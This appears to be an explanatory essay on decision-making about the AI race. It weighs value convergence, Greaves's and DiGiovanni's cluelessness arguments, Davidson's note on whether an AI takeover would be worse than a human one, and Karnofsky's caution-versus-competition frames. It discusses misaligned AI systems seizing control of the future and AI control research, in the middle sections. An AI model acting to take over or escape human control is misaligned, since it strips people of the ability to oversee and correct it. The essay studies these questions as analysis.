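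Now suppose that most minds converge. In this case they imagine an 80% chance that humanity survives, and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, or one millionth of the value of the best future. Improving the surviving future by that amount would add nearly as much. They think someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than either, so people should act much more on the assumption that minds converge, even if they aren't sure of it.

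If 20,000 people each raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000, they would remove the entire 20% risk. An unusually able person working on a neglected problem might contribute that much, but most people probably couldn't. Most people couldn't multiply their power a hundredfold either. If only one in a hundred of those who try would succeed, seeking power adds a hundred times less on average, and raising the chance of survival by one in ten million would match it. The conclusion is stronger because the calculation assumes that seeking power succeeds.

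This argument is less convincing once we include how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks that nobody converging is nine times as likely has to do nine times as much good in the other scenario to break even. Assuming seeking power succeeds, they would have to raise the chance of survival by about one in 11,000.

The calculation also compares two different maximums, the future you would create with all the power in the world in one scenario and the best feasible future in the other. Treating them as equally important is a choice. MacAskill separately argues for caring less about the scenario in which nobody converges, because he expects his preferences there to be closer to common sense and less concerned with filling galaxies. He and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable, and someone with different preferences could reach the opposite conclusion.

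MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful, such as a developer who might win. If nobody converges, raising her chance of controlling the world from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 of value by her own standards. If people do converge, raising humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points adds only 0.002, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers. She would have to think convergence at least five times as likely as non-convergence for improving humanity's chance of survival to be as good a choice as seeking control.

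If nobody converges and only a narrow range of futures would be good, someone who only chooses between leaders might find A's world and B's world both nearly worthless, so D would be far smaller than 0.2. It would be large only if she were easier to satisfy, or if A shared power with people like her and B didn't. In the second case, she could get much of what she wanted through trade, even if A's values were no closer to hers than B's.

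### Simple and complex cluelessness

So far, the example has assumed that A's values are better than B's and that we know it. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we can't tell which action would have better consequences. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

In Greaves's example of the harmless kind, she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and exactly when some couples conceive a child. A different child is born, who does different things, and the effects spread through every later generation. They don't fade with time, since later generations contain more people whose existence depends on the delay. We also can't expect them to cancel out, because if each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, a hundred times as many independent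 effects produce a net total about ten times as large, whether good or bad. So Greaves can't know whether helping will turn out better.

Greaves argues that this shouldn't bother us when we decide what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel in expected value, even though the actual effects won't. Some philosophers reject equal probabilities as a general rule because the result can depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability of red could be one half (red or not red) or much lower (one colour among many). Greaves replies that the rule can still work in clear cases, such as a coin we know nothing about.

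We face complex cluelessness, the troubling kind, when we have some reason to think that one action would tend to have much better long-run effects, some reason to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Assigning equal probabilities to the two conclusions doesn't help, because the arguments for them are of different kinds and don't mirror each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between troubling and untroubling cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

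The choice between the libertarian and religious developers involves both kinds. Whoever wins will change which people exist in a thousand years, but that alone gives us no reason to prefer either. The complex kind comes from what each would do on purpose. The libertarian would probably leave people free to find and correct moral mistakes, and leave more groups with something to trade. But he might also let anyone create digital minds that suffer, or let competition destroy much of what people value. The religious developer could permanently ban such cruelty, but he could also permanently ban the arguments that might show his faith to be false. People who have thought hard about politics still disagree about how to weigh freedom against protection, even when they consider only the next ten years.

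Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person might hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose D ranges from −0.2 to +0.2 across that set, and A is still the more careful leader.

| Assumptions | Values effect | Total, including 0.01 for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of lasting control, 95% chance of convergence | −0.003 to +0.003 | +0.007 to +0.013 |
| 30% chance of lasting control, 30% chance of convergence | −0.042 to +0.042 | −0.032 to +0.052 |
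| 90% chance of lasting control, 30% chance of convergence | −0.126 to +0.126 | −0.116 to +0.136 |

If convergence is very likely, A is better on every estimate, because the values effect is close to zero, leaving only the difference in caution. As lock-in becomes more likely, the values effect grows in both directions, so the choice matters more, but we know no more about which leader is better. Tarsney's model also includes events that erase the effects of earlier choices. More frequent events of this kind make lasting control less likely and move the whole range of estimates closer to zero, without favouring either leader.

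Greaves considers several rules for choosing when the estimates disagree. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on all the estimates, so either developer would be an acceptable choice in the last two rows. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so neither developer would be acceptable, which is a problem if one of them will win anyway. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether choosing A is permissible.

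### If we can't rank human rulers, can we rank AI rule?

People who say they can't rank human hegemons often still say a misaligned AI takeover would be worse than any of them. MacAskill challenges them in the Forethought essay on path dependence, arguing that both judgments require comparing one future civilisation with another.

He extends the challenge to human extinction. If other mammals survived us, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that some species would develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these leave about a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If we expected our replacements to do as well as we would, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears. People who value it more highly are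 assuming that humans would do better than their replacements.

A consistent reply could use ranges of estimates. Suppose a future under either human hegemon could be worth anything from 0.35 to 0.7, and a future under AI systems anything from 0 to 0.3. We could then say that AI rule would be worse than human rule without being able to say which hegemon was better. But this works only if the ranges don't overlap much, and MacAskill thinks human-run futures vary dramatically in value. If those futures ranged from 0 to 0.7 in value, AI rule could be better than rule by either hegemon on some estimates.

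Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, accepts the more radical conclusion that we can't rank AI rule either. By "unawareness" he means that we can picture most possible futures only vaguely and haven't thought of others. His example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. On one set of what he calls wild guesses, the research lowers the chance of a lasting AI takeover by two percentage points. It raises the chance of lasting rule by benevolent humans by one point, rule by malevolent humans by 0.1 points, and everything else by 0.9 points. He values the AI-run future at 0.7, the malevolent one at −0.2 and everything else at 0.

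If benevolent human rule is worth 2, the research improves the future by 0.0058. If it is worth only 0.2, the research makes the future worse by 0.0122, even though it reduces the chance of an AI takeover as intended. DiGiovanni thinks averaging such guesses would be arbitrary, since we have no way to know how much weight each deserves. With the other guesses unchanged, the research helps only if benevolent human rule is worth more than about 1.42, roughly twice as much as AI rule. It can therefore do harm even if benevolent people would do better than an AI that had seized power. One reason the threshold is so high is that nearly half of the probability taken from an AI takeover goes to "everything else", which he values at 0. If those outcomes were worth 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.97.

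In a later post, also called *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni sets out the general argument and replies to critics. He argues that to prefer one action for the sake of everyone who will ever live, we must expect that a better-informed version of ourselves would find its total consequences better. He thinks our understanding of those consequences is too coarse for us to expect this of any action. A common reply is that effects we haven't thought of should cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that whenever we discover a new consideration, we have to revise our view of the undiscovered ones, and we have no reason to expect the balance to stay exactly even.

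Other critics, including the philosophers Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen, argue that some actions are obviously better than others, so an argument that denies this must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that total consequences are too complicated for us to trust our intuitions about them. Richard Ngo objects that we never have a complete model of even simple decisions, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about all of them. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless once the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. That test is reasonable, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary. For instance, a person may know very little about a leader's effect on distant galaxies but still have good evidence that the leader ignores safety warnings.

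Even if DiGiovanni is right, rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion still apply. He adds that people who think they can set aside consequences they are clueless about should arguably prioritize nearer-term ones. They could then choose between leaders by asking how each would treat people over the next few decades, which is roughly what most people already do.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

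The caution effect also depends on what a misaligned takeover would replace. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, Tom Davidson (2025) compares a takeover by AI systems with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. He expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans. Developers can also monitor AI systems far more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

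But we should compare the AI systems that would actually take over with the people who would, and both probably have worse values than the average for their group. This could change the ranking. Suppose people's values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2, because we know less about what they will want. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, about 16% of each group would, and their average score would be about −1.5 for people and −2.1 for AI systems. The AI systems that take over are then worse than the people who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

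Davidson argues that this picture exaggerates the danger from AI. Whether a person or an AI seizes power depends more on their respect for laws and other people's freedom than on how good their goals are. Training might fail to give an AI that respect but still give it decent goals. Human usurpers, however, are likely to be self-obsessed and may be sadistic or vengeful, though a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people.

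His main worry about AI systems is that future training may consist mostly of automated tasks, which reward finishing the job rather than kindness. An AI with motives shaped by that training might use most of the future for something people would find worthless. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

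*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls losing control of a misaligned superintelligence the worst possible scenario. But it describes such a system as deeply antagonistic to human interests, which makes that conclusion unsurprising. Davidson asks how likely an AI that takes over is to be that antagonistic. His note can't settle this, because its evidence about AI systems' values comes mostly from the behavior of much weaker systems trained with today's methods.

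If he is right, reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth less than it seems. Suppose a future under AI rule would be worth 0.3, one under a human usurper 0.2, and an ordinary future 0.5. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points would add 0.004 if an ordinary future took its place. But an AI that obeys people perfectly also gives great power to whoever controls it, a dilemma that *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes. If a leader cut the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points but raised the risk of a human one by the same amount, the future would be worth 0.002 less on average. A cautious leader should therefore limit its own power as well as its AI.

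### Caution and competition

Much of the public disagreement about the AI race is about which of the two effects is larger. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes a "competition" frame, which focuses on which governments, companies and people will make the key decisions, from a "caution" frame, which focuses on how the transition happens, and especially on whether developers rush it.

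Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, followed by a world in which rivals with very advanced technology race to multiply and expand, or go to war. He thinks a negotiated settlement that limits what each country can do would be better, and that it would be best to delay irreversible steps until people had reflected together on what they want. He allows exceptions to this order. For example, rivalry could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

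The two frames often lead to opposite advice. Someone focused on competition may want their country to build AI as fast as possible and take a hard line with rivals. Someone focused on caution may want less investment and more trust between the rivals. We can use the formula to estimate how much risk speed could justify. Suppose hurrying would raise A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the values effect is 0.042, so that hurrying adds 0.0042. In a future worth 0.5, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the total risk of a takeover by less than 0.84 percentage points. If convergence is 95% likely, the limit falls to 0.06 points. If we can't tell whose values are better, hurrying might do harm even if it added no risk.

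Karnofsky fears that people will pay too much attention to competition by default, because helping the good side win is exciting and can be lucrative, people tend to be overconfident about which side is good, and misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for competition, but they don't show that the leader's values matter little. He takes both frames seriously and says he is quite uncertain which matters more.

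The answer depends a lot on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

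Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a democratic lead is vital. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. *Against racing to AGI* quotes this passage before arguing for the opposite policy. His concern is plausible without any theory of the far future, because losing could be terrible for the people who lived through it. To make the same case about the next million years, he would also have to show that the winner's advantage would last, that reflection wouldn't erase the difference between the two sides, and that his side's lasting rule would be better.

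The best long-run argument for a democratic leader is probably that people have more chances to correct mistakes and to bargain when citizens can remove their rulers and many groups keep some power. But this argument favours a country only while it keeps its democratic institutions, which control of advanced AI might destroy, and it applies equally to any other country that builds similar ones. A critic could add that majorities sometimes vote for cruel or careless policies, and that a government with fewer checks might find it easier to stop a dangerous project. Greaves thinks we may be clueless about questions like how much weight each of these points deserves.

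Others think that nobody wins a race of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison's success with electricity didn't make his descendants emperors, and all developed countries now have electricity. If AI turned out to be a normal transformative technology, L and the values effect would both be close to zero. The post only supposes that AI is like this, and the supposition would not hold if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves and keep rivals from copying them.

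Another version of the claim is that the winner might lose too. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, several cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. The version on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes people racing from incentives that make racing worthwhile. If all the horses hold soldiers, a city gains nothing by having the biggest one, and another city's haste is no reason to hurry. If some hold treasure and others hold soldiers, it matters a great deal which city checks its horse before opening the gate.

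People who can't tell which leader would be better still have options. Karnofsky recommends alignment research and work to give governments more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers, whichever country comes out ahead. With a 30% chance of lasting control and a 70% chance that values don't converge, an improvement that would make the future 0.05 better under either leader is worth about 0.01 on average. That is as much as the caution effect in the first example, and it doesn't require knowing who will win or who should win.
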